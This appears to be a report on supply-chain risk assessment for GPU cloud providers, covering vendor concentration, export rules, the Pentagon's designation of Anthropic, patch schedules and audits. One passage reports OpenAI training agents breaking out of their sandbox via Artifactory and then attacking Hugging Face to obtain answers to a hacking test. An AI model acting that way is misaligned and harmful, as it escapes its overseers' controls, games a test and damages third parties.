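Nvidia's data-centre business took in $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025. AMD, its nearest rival in GPUs, took in $4.3 billion from data centres in roughly the same period, including sales of ordinary server processors. Both companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their GPUs. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 71% in the third quarter of 2025, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher.

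Data-centre GPUs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK hynix shipped 62% of HBM in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. These shares can change within a year, so each assessment needs current figures.

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. The index for HBM is 62² + 21² + 17² = 4,574. A monopoly scores 10,000, and the 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

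A provider can calculate the same index for its own purchases, layer by layer. In an invented example, a provider buys 70% of its GPUs from Nvidia and 30% from AMD.

| Layer | Where the provider's GPUs come from | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPU design | Nvidia 70%, AMD 30% | 5,800 |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC 100% | 10,000 |
| HBM | SK hynix 60%, Samsung 25%, Micron 15% | 4,450 |

Adding AMD cut the index for GPU design from 10,000 to 5,800 but didn't change the index for manufacture. The HBM figure understates the dependence on individual suppliers, because a GPU vendor has to test and approve each maker's memory for each GPU model. If only SK hynix's memory is approved for a GPU model, Samsung can't make up a shortage at short notice.

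### Why a second GPU vendor is hard to add

Software is usually the biggest obstacle. Many tenants have written or tuned programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Popular tools such as PyTorch and vLLM also run on AMD's GPUs, but a tenant with its own low-level code has to rewrite and retest it.

Networking makes it hard to mix GPU vendors within a cluster. Nvidia connects GPUs inside a server or rack with its own NVLink technology. GPUs working on one large model constantly exchange data through software tuned for that hardware. A provider would normally build a separate cluster for a second vendor's GPUs, so it couldn't replace a broken Nvidia GPU with an AMD one.

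Lead times add to the delay because GPU vendors book factory and memory capacity well ahead. A provider that turns to AMD during an Nvidia shortage has to queue with other buyers doing the same. It also has to prepare power and cooling for the new racks, train technicians, and assess another set of firmware, drivers and container tools.

A managed platform is the easiest place for a provider to introduce a second chip vendor, because tenants usually don't know or care which chip produced an answer. The provider can move its own inference service to that vendor long before it can persuade tenants who rent whole servers to switch.

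### What a provider's own chips change

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips of their own. These chips replace Nvidia's in part of each provider's fleet and give the provider access to firmware source code that it could otherwise only request. Thiergart and colleagues list custom development as one response to components with unacceptable supply-chain risk, provided that the buyer keeps the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain the custom components.

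But TSMC also makes the chips that cloud providers design themselves, and these chips use HBM from the same three companies. Some also add a supplier, such as Broadcom, which has worked with Google on its chips. The provider now depends on its own engineers instead of Nvidia's, and outsiders may have less opportunity to find their mistakes, since far fewer people can buy the chip and test it. A neocloud can't take this route because designing a competitive chip costs too much.

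### Shared flaws and shortages

Dependence on one supplier creates two risks that call for different remedies. A single flaw can reach many clouds at once, as happened with Nvidia's container toolkit, and a single shortage can stop many providers from expanding. A flaw threatens machines that are already running, possibly within hours. If TSMC's factories stopped, installed GPUs would keep running and providers would have time to react.

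How long a provider can withstand a GPU shortage depends on how many spares it has. If 5% of the GPUs in the hypothetical 8,000-GPU cluster need replacing each year, that is 400 GPUs, so a stock of 200 would last about six months. Spares don't protect against a driver flaw, because they need the same driver. Quick patching and strong isolation between tenants reduce that risk, but they don't help with a shortage.

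The strongest reason to use a second vendor is to protect supply. If one vendor cuts a provider's allocation, the other may still deliver. Having two vendors also gives the provider more bargaining power over contract terms. Thiergart and colleagues call for diverse suppliers of critical components where feasible, and for compensating safeguards where the market offers too little choice.

For security, the answer depends on how the provider combines the two products. Suppose each vendor's product independently has a 10% chance each year of a flaw that lets an attacker both read data and stop the product.

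| Arrangement | Chance that an attacker can steal the model | Chance that the whole service stops |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 10% | 10% |
| Two vendors, with a copy of the model on each | 19% | 1% |
| Two vendors' products in a row, protecting the same data | 1% | 19% |

In the second row, the thief needs a flaw in only one of the two products, and the chance that at least one has a flaw is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The service stops completely only if both products fail, which has a probability of 0.1², or 1%, though half of it stops far more often. In the third row the two numbers are reversed, so the chance of theft is 1% and the chance of a complete stop is 19%. Thiergart and colleagues want the third arrangement for links between secure sites, with two encryption devices from different suppliers on the same line, so that an eavesdropper must defeat both.

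Splitting a fleet between Nvidia and AMD protects availability but makes model theft somewhat more likely, unless the provider keeps the most valuable weights on one vendor's chips. Shared parts, such as BMC firmware used in both vendors' servers, make the two vendors' risks less independent and the table less reliable.

The extra work of supporting a second vendor's chips also makes security harder. Anthropic, which runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, reported in September 2025 that a compiler bug specific to Google's chips had degraded some of Claude's answers. Nobody attacked the system, but engineers had one more layer of code to search for the fault. A hyperscaler can afford a second team for this work. If a small neocloud already struggles to patch one vendor's software, I would spend its money on spares and patching before adding a second vendor.

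### US bans and exclusion orders

A government can bar a supplier whose equipment has passed every technical test. Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 stops federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial part of any system. A cloud provider could therefore lose its federal business because of a Huawei switch in a data centre that serves only commercial customers.

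Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, officials can by order add companies to the government's list of restricted suppliers. Contractors have to check the list at least every three months. The first public order, in September 2025, named Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software.

A further ban starts in December 2027 and covers many electronic products that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers, including the memory maker CXMT. A provider that sells to US agencies should already be asking its server makers whose memory they use, since a server bought today may still be running when the ban starts.

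### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the two designations.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In a four-page risk memo, the Pentagon had warned of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling or altering Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would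 have to supply a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use.

The government then argued that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new model. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. Lin noted that many defence software vendors could try to hide something in an update.

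Model poisoning is a real danger, which is a reason to examine every closed model but not to rate Claude worse than a competitor's model.

Lin also found procedural errors that a private assessor could easily repeat. The official who wrote the risk memo was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, although the regulations assign that assessment to the intelligence under secretary. The Pentagon said that no milder measure would work but left no record of considering any. Lin held that the designation violated the governing law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

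On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on the 2018 Act. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the Act's verbs broadly. To "manipulate" a system can mean simply to control it, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something, so the government did not have to show bad motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and is critical of the ruling.

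The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently. Section 3252 refers to what "an adversary" may do, while the majority found no requirement of hostile intent in the 2018 Act. The courts also disagreed on whether there was a constitutional violation, and the D.C. Circuit found none. While its ruling stands, an assessor can't assume that the 2018 Act applies only to adversaries who mean harm.

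The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed similar rulings, but three cases are a small sample.

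Several cloud providers offer Claude to companies and also sell to the Pentagon. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. That statement was about the designation Lin later ruled unlawful, so a provider should get legal advice before applying it to the designation still in force. In the meantime, the provider needs to know which of its defence services include Claude.

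The ruling may matter even to cloud providers that don't use or offer Claude, because they also have acceptable-use policies. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

### The US rule on remote GPU access

Export controls used to apply to shipments of the chips themselves, so a Chinese company that couldn't import an advanced GPU could often rent one in another country. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule in November to stop this workaround (BIS, 2026).

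According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), companies have needed a licence since 19 November to export or transfer advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide.

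"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 GPUs

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. For the newer B200, which scores about 36,000, it is about 330 GPUs. If the hypothetical cluster used H100s, renting a tenth of it to such customers would put the provider over the threshold. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so splitting the customers between two linked sites doesn't reduce the total.

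Under the rule, a provider's supply risk depends partly on who its customers are. A server maker now has reason to ask who a neocloud's tenants are before shipping to it, and the neocloud may have to ask tenants that resell capacity who their customers are. Checking once isn't enough, because a change of use after delivery can also require a licence.

Providers that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". In May, BIS (2026) had issued guidance that bona fide data-centre operators didn't have to stop ongoing activities if they otherwise followed the export rules. Providers that treated that guidance as final now need to check again whether they can continue those activities. The rule could change again, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

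The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the US. A local neocloud in Malaysia may therefore wait longer for its GPUs than a US hyperscaler nearby.

Washington has loosened other controls. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule under which officials review exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. Exporters must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips.

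### China's questions about backdoors

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful GPU that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no test results with the summons. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, replied that the company's GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have them, because attackers could exploit them too.

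An assessor can't fully confirm either position. A provider can watch a GPU server's network traffic for unexplained connections, but a dormant shutdown function would send nothing. Attestation would not reveal a function that Nvidia had put into signed firmware. An assessor can accurately record that nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and that closed firmware prevents outsiders from ruling one out. Outsiders face the same limit with other vendors' closed firmware.

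The assessment should list openly documented features separately. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional monitoring software that can help customers check where their GPUs are. The software isn't a backdoor, because customers have to install it, but it collects data about the fleet and needs the same review as any other monitoring program. If a government made location checks compulsory, the assessor would have a documented function to test instead of an allegation.

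### EU rules on suppliers

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict "high-risk" suppliers in critical sectors. The Commission could identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, and companies based in or controlled from those countries could then lose access to sensitive parts of EU networks. Mobile operators would have to remove those companies' equipment. The proposal still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so a provider should treat it as a possible loss of supply rather than a current ban. It matters most for long-lived equipment, such as network switches.

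Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is already in force, EU financial regulators directly supervise technology companies that they designate as "critical" because banks and insurers depend heavily on them. The first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Designation reflects a company's importance and doesn't mean regulators found it unsafe. Supervisors can demand documents, inspect companies and make recommendations about subcontractors, so a designated provider may have to explain its dependence on Nvidia to a regulator. Neoclouds weren't on the list, but one that supplies a listed hyperscaler could expect some of the same questions.

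### Separating evidence from policy

Most of these government actions don't depend on a technical fault in the product.

| Action | Main basis | Published technical evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 ban | Ownership and jurisdiction | Some on Huawei, but the ban doesn't depend on it | In force |
| Anthropic designation under the 2018 Act | Contract terms and trust | Lin found none specific to Claude | Upheld; rehearing request undecided on 20 November |
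| Remote GPU access rule | Where the customer has its headquarters | Not relevant; the chips aren't accused of any fault | In force; comments open |
| China's questions about the H20 | Alleged hidden functions | None with the summons | Nvidia denies it; no public resolution |
| Revised EU Cybersecurity Act | The supplier's country and control | Not required | Proposed |
| EU oversight of critical providers | Importance to finance | Not required | In force |

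Unlike the other suppliers, Huawei has a substantial public technical record. A British centre that Huawei owned and funded examined the company's source code for years under government oversight. In 2019 the oversight board, chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, reported that poor software engineering had created significant security risks. British officials didn't believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. An assessor can use these findings whether or not a ban applies, and a provider outside the United States might reject Huawei's equipment because of them.

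The assessment record should keep separate technical and legal entries for a supplier under government restrictions. The technical entry lists what was tested, the version, and the findings. The legal entry lists the law or order, the customers and countries it covers, its start date, any pending appeal, and the stated reason. A ban can make a product unusable for a federal customer without changing its firmware's vulnerability rating. But it should raise the likelihood of losing the supply, even for a provider that the ban doesn't yet cover.

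The assessment should cover a supplier's ownership even if the supplier isn't banned, because a government may be able to compel a company under its jurisdiction to help with spying, and this affects the threat rating. The assessor should record which law or ownership link creates the concern, so that later readers don't mistake it for a discovered flaw.

Governments may also have classified evidence, so "no public technical evidence" is more accurate than "no evidence", and much more accurate than "safe". For Claude, the technical entry might read "closed model; hidden behaviour can't be ruled out by testing; no known difference from comparable models". The legal entry would read "excluded from covered Pentagon procurement under the 2018 Act; rehearing requested 13 October 2026". Only the legal entry would change if the full court overturned the designation.

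## When and how often to reassess

A cloud provider needs to reassess each supplier on a regular schedule and also when something changes. A court ruling can change the legal findings about a supplier overnight, and a driver update can make the technical findings out of date. A provider that only reviews each supplier once a year will rely on old findings for much of that year.

### Events and the calendar

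| Event | What may no longer hold | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware or driver | Known hashes and earlier test results | The changed version, including any repeat S.A.F.E. review |
| Serious flaw | The component's grade | Which machines have the flaw, and signs that someone has used it |
| Breach at a supplier | Trust in its keys and recent releases | Every credential it holds, and everything it published since the breach began |
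| Change of ownership | The legal entry and the old owner's promises | Control, support terms and product plans |
| New subprocessor | The list of companies that can reach the data | The new company, before the deadline for objecting |
| New hardware generation | Most technical findings | Firmware, isolation and attestation, from the beginning |

A change of ownership can affect security even when the new owner is reputable. Nvidia bought Lepton, a well-rated GPU cloud startup, in April 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, the product later lost working features, including the ability to start health checks on the underlying machines. A provider that relied on those checks would have needed to replace them.

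Scheduled reviews catch changes that nobody announces. LiteLLM relaxed its release approvals in the week of the October attack without notifying users. But scheduled reviews are too slow on their own. A provider that reviewed Nvidia's container toolkit only in January would have caught the September 2024 flaw more than three months after the fix.

### Intervals in published rules

Some of the most specific published intervals come from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) divides certified services into four classes, with the tightest timings for Class D. These are the longest recommended gaps between checks for weaknesses:

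| What the provider checks | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of similar machines | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Everything likely to drift from its approved state | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Everything else | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |

Providers must also check things that aren't machines, such as written procedures, at least every three months. They should check a sample of anything new or significantly changed, regardless of the schedule.

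Providers have between 12 hours and 192 days to reduce a flaw's danger, depending on the class, the possible harm to agencies, and whether attackers could probably exploit the flaw and reach it from the internet. The clock starts when the provider evaluates the flaw, so a provider can meet the deadline even if a slow evaluation delayed its response. It can also meet the deadline with a temporary safeguard that reduces the harm enough.

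FedRAMP (2026) calls the monthly scans that most of its older certified services follow "insufficient". It had planned to make the new rules mandatory in June 2027 but brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that don't comply by 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan will lose their certification.

FedRAMP moved the date because CISA told federal agencies in a June 2026 directive to fix dangerous flaws quickly and let minor ones wait. The directive doesn't bind contractors, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but agencies must review their contracts with them. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the deadlines. "Exposed" means that untrusted people can reach the system over a public network.

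| Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained | Not exposed, no known attacks | Exposed, no known attacks | Not exposed, known attacks | Exposed, known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days* |
| Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days* | 3 days* |

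*The agency must also look for signs of a break-in.

A GPU cloud provider has to decide whether a machine that runs tenants' containers counts as "exposed". Suppose a new toolkit flaw gives attackers total control, they can automate the attack, and nobody has reported one. The provider has 60 days if it treats the host as internal and three days if it treats the host as exposed. "Exposed" is the better answer if anyone with a credit card can rent a container on that host.

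### A schedule by component

FedRAMP's intervals apply to broad groups of systems. A provider can adapt them to its own components, for example like this:

| Component | Routine check | Fuller review | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC and server firmware | Hashes on a daily sample, and on every server that changes tenant | Yearly, and for each new server model | It changes rarely, but malicious code in it can survive a reinstallation |
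| GPU driver, container toolkit and runtime | Versions on every machine, daily | Every three months | Tenants' code reaches them, and the four toolkit flaws came only five to twelve months apart |
| Gateway library and other critical packages | Every release | Release process every three months | Maintainers can change their approval rules without notice |
| Separation between tenants | Two-account test monthly, and after network changes | Yearly, by an outside tester | One wrong setting can undo it |
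| Companies that run models or hold data | Subprocessor list monthly; planted keys at irregular times | Every six months | They can move data to another host without changing the product |
| Legal status | Every three months, the minimum for US federal contractors | When a relevant law or order changes | Officials can restrict a supplier by order |
| Power supplies | Faults as they occur | At contract renewal | They hold no data and are easy to replace |

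Software can do the daily version checks, but reviewing a supplier's release process takes a person's time. The provider should therefore reserve the three-month review interval for packages it has graded critical.

### Why GPU fleets take so long to patch

When a server leaves a large training job for an update, the others usually have to stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Tenants therefore want to choose when updates happen.

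Nvidia (2026) rents GPU capacity from cloud companies and publishes what it expects of them. It wants to be able to defer planned maintenance for at least two weeks, though the provider can cut that period to minutes in an emergency. It also expects providers to roll out firmware updates in stages, stop if a stage fails, and let the tenant try new firmware on a small cluster first. These are sensible terms for protecting a job, but the ordinary two-week deferral can leave a flaw in Nvidia's own software unpatched for longer.

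Firmware and driver versions that depend on each other add to the delay. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, connected by nine switch trays. SemiAnalysis explains that the firmware on the trays, switches and network cards has to match, and that the switch firmware works only with certain driver versions. The operator therefore has to load a tested combination of versions across the whole rack.

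The operator first drains the rack by giving it no new jobs and waiting for the current ones to end. Bringing a new or rebuilt rack into service takes nine hours to several days. A routine update requires no mechanical work, but the operator still has to test the connections between GPUs and run trial jobs.

The provider may also have to wait for its server maker to supply a fix. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers flaws in a security component, including one that could let a privileged attacker falsify attestation keys. AMD sent the corrected firmware to server makers and told operators to get the update from them.

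Providers rarely have a good reason to run an old container toolkit, because they can usually replace it while jobs are running. Yet in its 2025 tests, SemiAnalysis escaped from containers at more than a dozen providers that hadn't installed the fix released that July. In 2026, Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the neoclouds they tested tracked security notices automatically, and that most patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

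### Advance notice and who gets it

Under an embargo, a vendor tells selected companies about a flaw before telling the public, and they agree to keep it secret until a set date. Early notice matters because a public notice reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. That notice can come long after the flaw is reported. About two months passed between Wiz's contest entry and Nvidia's public fix for the toolkit flaw of July 2025.

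Nvidia's embargo programme gives cloud providers advance notice of security flaws, but accounts differ on what members may do with it. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that they could install patches before a flaw became public. In August 2026, Nanos and colleagues described members preparing patches to release promptly on the day of disclosure. A provider should find out whether it may install patches early, because doing so prevents far more exposure than waiting for disclosure.

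Nvidia's *PSIRT Policies* (2022) promises notice in most cases, through either "targeted communications" or a public bulletin, but doesn't say who qualifies for targeted communications. It also doesn't guarantee any particular fix. SemiAnalysis says that top-tier providers are in the programme, which suggests that many small neoclouds, resellers and companies with their own GPU servers are not. Those outside it have to wait for the bulletin, although Nvidia's *Vulnerability Response* says that customers of Nvidia's enterprise software can sign up for email alerts.

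Even a fairly large provider can be left out of the programme. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vultr* that Vultr, which was valued at $3.5 billion and had 32 regions, joined only after SemiAnalysis tested its service. Some of the GPU software on its test cluster was more than a year old, a more basic problem than late notice. Vultr then approached AMD, apparently prompting it to start a similar programme.

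Kubernetes has its own embargo process for security flaws. Nvidia requires any company that sells it managed Kubernetes to take part or be trying to join, and to patch during the embargo without revealing the flaw. An assessor can ask a neocloud which embargo programmes it belongs to and, as better evidence, how many days it took to patch its last three serious flaws.

### What a week's delay costs

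Suppose a provider has 10,000 vulnerable servers and patches 500 a day, starting seven days after disclosure. The work takes 20 days. An average server waits seven days for the work to begin and ten more for its turn:

10,000 × (7 + 10) = 170,000 server-days

If the provider starts at once, exposure falls to 10,000 × 10 = 100,000 server-days. The same method gives the results of other plans:

| Plan | Exposure after disclosure, in server-days | Last server patched |
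|---|---|---|
| Start after 7 days, 500 a day | 170,000 | Day 27 |
| Start after 7 days, 1,000 a day | 120,000 | Day 17 |
| Start at once, 500 a day | 100,000 | Day 20 |
| Start 7 days before disclosure, 500 a day | 42,250 | Day 13 |

In this example, removing the delay saves more than doubling the speed does. The last plan does best because 3,500 servers are already safe on the day of disclosure, but it requires an embargo that allows early installation.

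The average of 17 days in the first plan doesn't show that waits range from seven to 27 days, or which servers wait longest. Suppose that 2,000 of the servers run containers from unrelated tenants. They contribute 18,000 server-days of exposure if they are patched first and 50,000 if they are patched last. The fleet's total is 170,000 either way, but patching them last is considerably more dangerous.

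A server-day count also gives every day equal weight. If a working attack appears on day five, the provider that started at once still has 7,500 vulnerable servers and the one that waited has all 10,000, but an attacker may need only one. To meet a three-day deadline, the provider must patch about 3,300 servers a day. At 500 a day, it would need a temporary safeguard for most of the fleet, such as refusing new container images.

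### Does AI make faster review necessary?

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA thinks AI has increased the pressure to fix security flaws, citing AI's effect on the number found and the shrinking time in which to fix them. Nanos and colleagues expected to see this in the CVE catalogue but mostly didn't.

| Flaws counted by August 2026 | Result | Caveat |
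|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU driver, CUDA, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker | No clear change | Swamped reviewers may be publishing entries late |
| Linux kernel | No significant change | June was about average, but August was on course for a record |
| Software from members of Project Glasswing | Significant rise on the year before, compared with similar organisations | Members gain good publicity from reporting many fixes |
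| Nvidia's and AMD's AI software | Rise | More people use it, its code changes faster, and AI may be adding bugs |

Project Glasswing is an Anthropic programme in which member organisations use its models to look for flaws. The Glasswing result held up with several comparison groups. However, Nanos and colleagues admit that they discarded many tests that found no effect, which makes it more likely that the result is due to chance. If 20 independent tests look for effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

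The tone had changed by 30 November, when Nanos and colleagues put "Rising CVE Counts" in the subtitle of *Cybersecurity Monday* and called this the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. They list PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in the PHP programming language, among recent events. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that researchers had found the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models.

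A count of published flaws is a poor measure of how quickly anyone can exploit them. The best evidence of that speed comes from an accident at OpenAI, which Nanos and colleagues reconstructed in August. During training, AI agents without internet access attacked Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages. They got online through it in May, and in June a newer model found a flaw that let it run code there. OpenAI repaired the service on 4 July, but agents had broken in again by 8 July.

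From 9 July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a hacking test. They used malicious dataset descriptions to run code on its machines, and 13 hours later they had administrator control of several Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on 13 July. OpenAI discovered its agents' role six days later.

Faster patching would have stopped only part of this. The Artifactory flaw was new, so no patch existed when the agents found it. The agents also used a public Linux flaw, which Nanos and colleagues guess was one published on 23 May. If they are right, a monthly patch cycle would have fixed it in time. Hugging Face also had no rule to reject containers configured to run with special privileges. A configuration review could have found this gap at any time.

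AI may also weaken embargoes. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, considers bugs found with AI "pretty much by definition not secret", since other people with the same model can find them too. Nanos and colleagues repeat this argument but still recommend joining Nvidia's programme. Their advice is reasonable because even a leaky embargo gives the provider time to test a patch.

There is therefore a strong case for checking versions daily and having a fast emergency route, even though the flaw counts are mixed. There is much less reason to send suppliers questionnaires more often. Hurried changes are also risky, as in November, when a router upgrade led the US aviation regulator to halt flights. Staged updates are still worthwhile, with short stages when the flaw is dangerous.

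### Records that an outsider can check

A dashboard that shows every server's current status as green provides very little evidence of their status last month. Nvidia calls a system auditable if its records identify who did what, to which target, when and with what result, in enough detail to reconstruct the event. For patching, each entry needs a permanent server ID, the version found, and when and how the provider found that version. The record should also give the dates of the supplier's notice and the fix, and the name of whoever approved any exception.

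The record must include machines that didn't report. If 9,500 of 10,000 servers report and all of them have the patch, the provider has confirmed the patch on only 95% of its fleet. FedRAMP sensibly counts both a failure in the detection process and an outdated description of a safeguard as vulnerabilities.

The provider can make later edits detectable by including a hash of each day's record in the next day's record and sending the newest hash to an outsider. If anyone then changes an old entry, the hashes will no longer match. An entry could still have been false when the provider wrote it, so the outsider should also pick some servers at random and ask for fresh attestation reports.

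Records also have to be kept until the next review. Nvidia asks its cloud suppliers to keep audit logs for at least 30 days and evidence about security incidents for at least 12 months. A reviewer who comes every three months could find two-thirds of the audit logs gone. FedRAMP says its rules on sharing certification data start to apply to existing services on 1 January 2027, with extra time until each service's next independent assessment.

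### The trouble with outside security ratings

Many commercial security ratings are based on scans of what a company exposes to the internet. Such a scan might detect an open BMC, but it can't identify which container toolkit runs inside the fleet. A provider can therefore score well and still have any of the isolation failures found in SemiAnalysis's cluster tests.

SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX ratings are more thorough, combining hands-on tests, document reviews and customers' comments. But they reflect only the test environment at the time of the test, and a provider can fall behind the following week.

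The criteria can also be flawed. One of them, reproduced in vCluster's *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide*, calls for "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only", which treats a commercial product as a sign of safety. The provider with the worst isolation failure in the 2026 tests could have met that criterion, read literally, because it was running vCluster, though in a configuration unsuitable for unrelated customers.

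Another criterion is membership of Nvidia's embargo programme, which shows that a provider gets early warnings but not that it acts on them. An assessor can start a review when a rating falls, but shouldn't postpone the next check because the rating is stable.

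## What standard cloud audits show about AI components

Suppliers often send an audit report instead of completing a security questionnaire, and cloud providers do the same for their own customers. This saves time, but whoever reads the report needs to know what the auditor examined, which for GPU servers is often less than they would expect.

### Grades of evidence

A hyperscaler about to rent GPUs from a neocloud could get five kinds of evidence on whether tenants can reach the servers' BMCs.

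| Evidence | Example | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's statement | "Tenants can't reach the BMCs" | What the supplier has committed itself to | That the statement is true |
| Document | A network diagram | How the supplier meant to build the network | That staff built it that way |
| Independent audit report | An auditor checked who may change the firewall rules | That an outsider saw evidence of a particular control | Anything the auditor didn't test |
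| Technical measurement | A network scan, or a GPU's attestation report | The state of certain machines at one moment | The state of other machines, or of the same ones next week |
| Assessor's own test | An attempt to reach a BMC from a tenant's account | Whether that attempt works | That a different attack would fail |

Evidence lower in the table is usually more direct but narrower. A test from a tenant's account can't show whether the neocloud cancels an employee's access on the day they leave, but an auditor can check this by comparing staff records with the list of active accounts. The hyperscaler should therefore grade the evidence for each claim separately, not the supplier as a whole. If the audit report is clean but a test finds that tenants can reach the BMCs, the hyperscaler should rely on the test result for that claim.

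The evidence in an audit report can also be weaker than it appears. Auditors can check a control by questioning staff, watching them work, inspecting records, or repeating the control themselves. If the auditor only questioned staff, the result is little better than the supplier's own statement.

### How a SOC 2 report treats suppliers

SOC 2 is the audit US customers most often ask for. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and only a licensed accountant may sign the report. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki explains that SOC 2 is not a certification, although it gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. A report can cover any of five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Auditors may therefore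 have examined different things at two companies that both have SOC 2 reports.

The criteria describe what a company must achieve. The company writes its own controls to meet them, and the auditor judges whether those controls are adequate. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For a GPU cloud, a Type 1 report might show that a patching process existed on 30 June, but not that anyone followed it.

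Criterion CC9.2 requires a company to assess and manage risks from its vendors and business partners. The AICPA's guidance lists "points of focus", such as setting requirements for vendors, reviewing their performance and planning how to end the relationship. A company can meet the criterion without addressing each one.

The report treats some suppliers as subservice organisations, meaning that the provider depends on their controls to keep its promises to customers. A neocloud that runs machines for a hyperscaler would normally be one. Nvidia and the server maker would normally be ordinary vendors, because they sell a product that the provider operates, and the report may not name them.

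An audit can handle a subservice organisation in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also tests the supplier's relevant controls, and the supplier must cooperate and make its own formal statement about them. Under the carve-out method, the report leaves out the supplier's controls but lists the ones the company assumes the supplier has. Carve-outs are much more common because they need less cooperation. Under a carve-out, a customer of the hyperscaler would also have to read the neocloud's report, and possibly a third from the building's owner.

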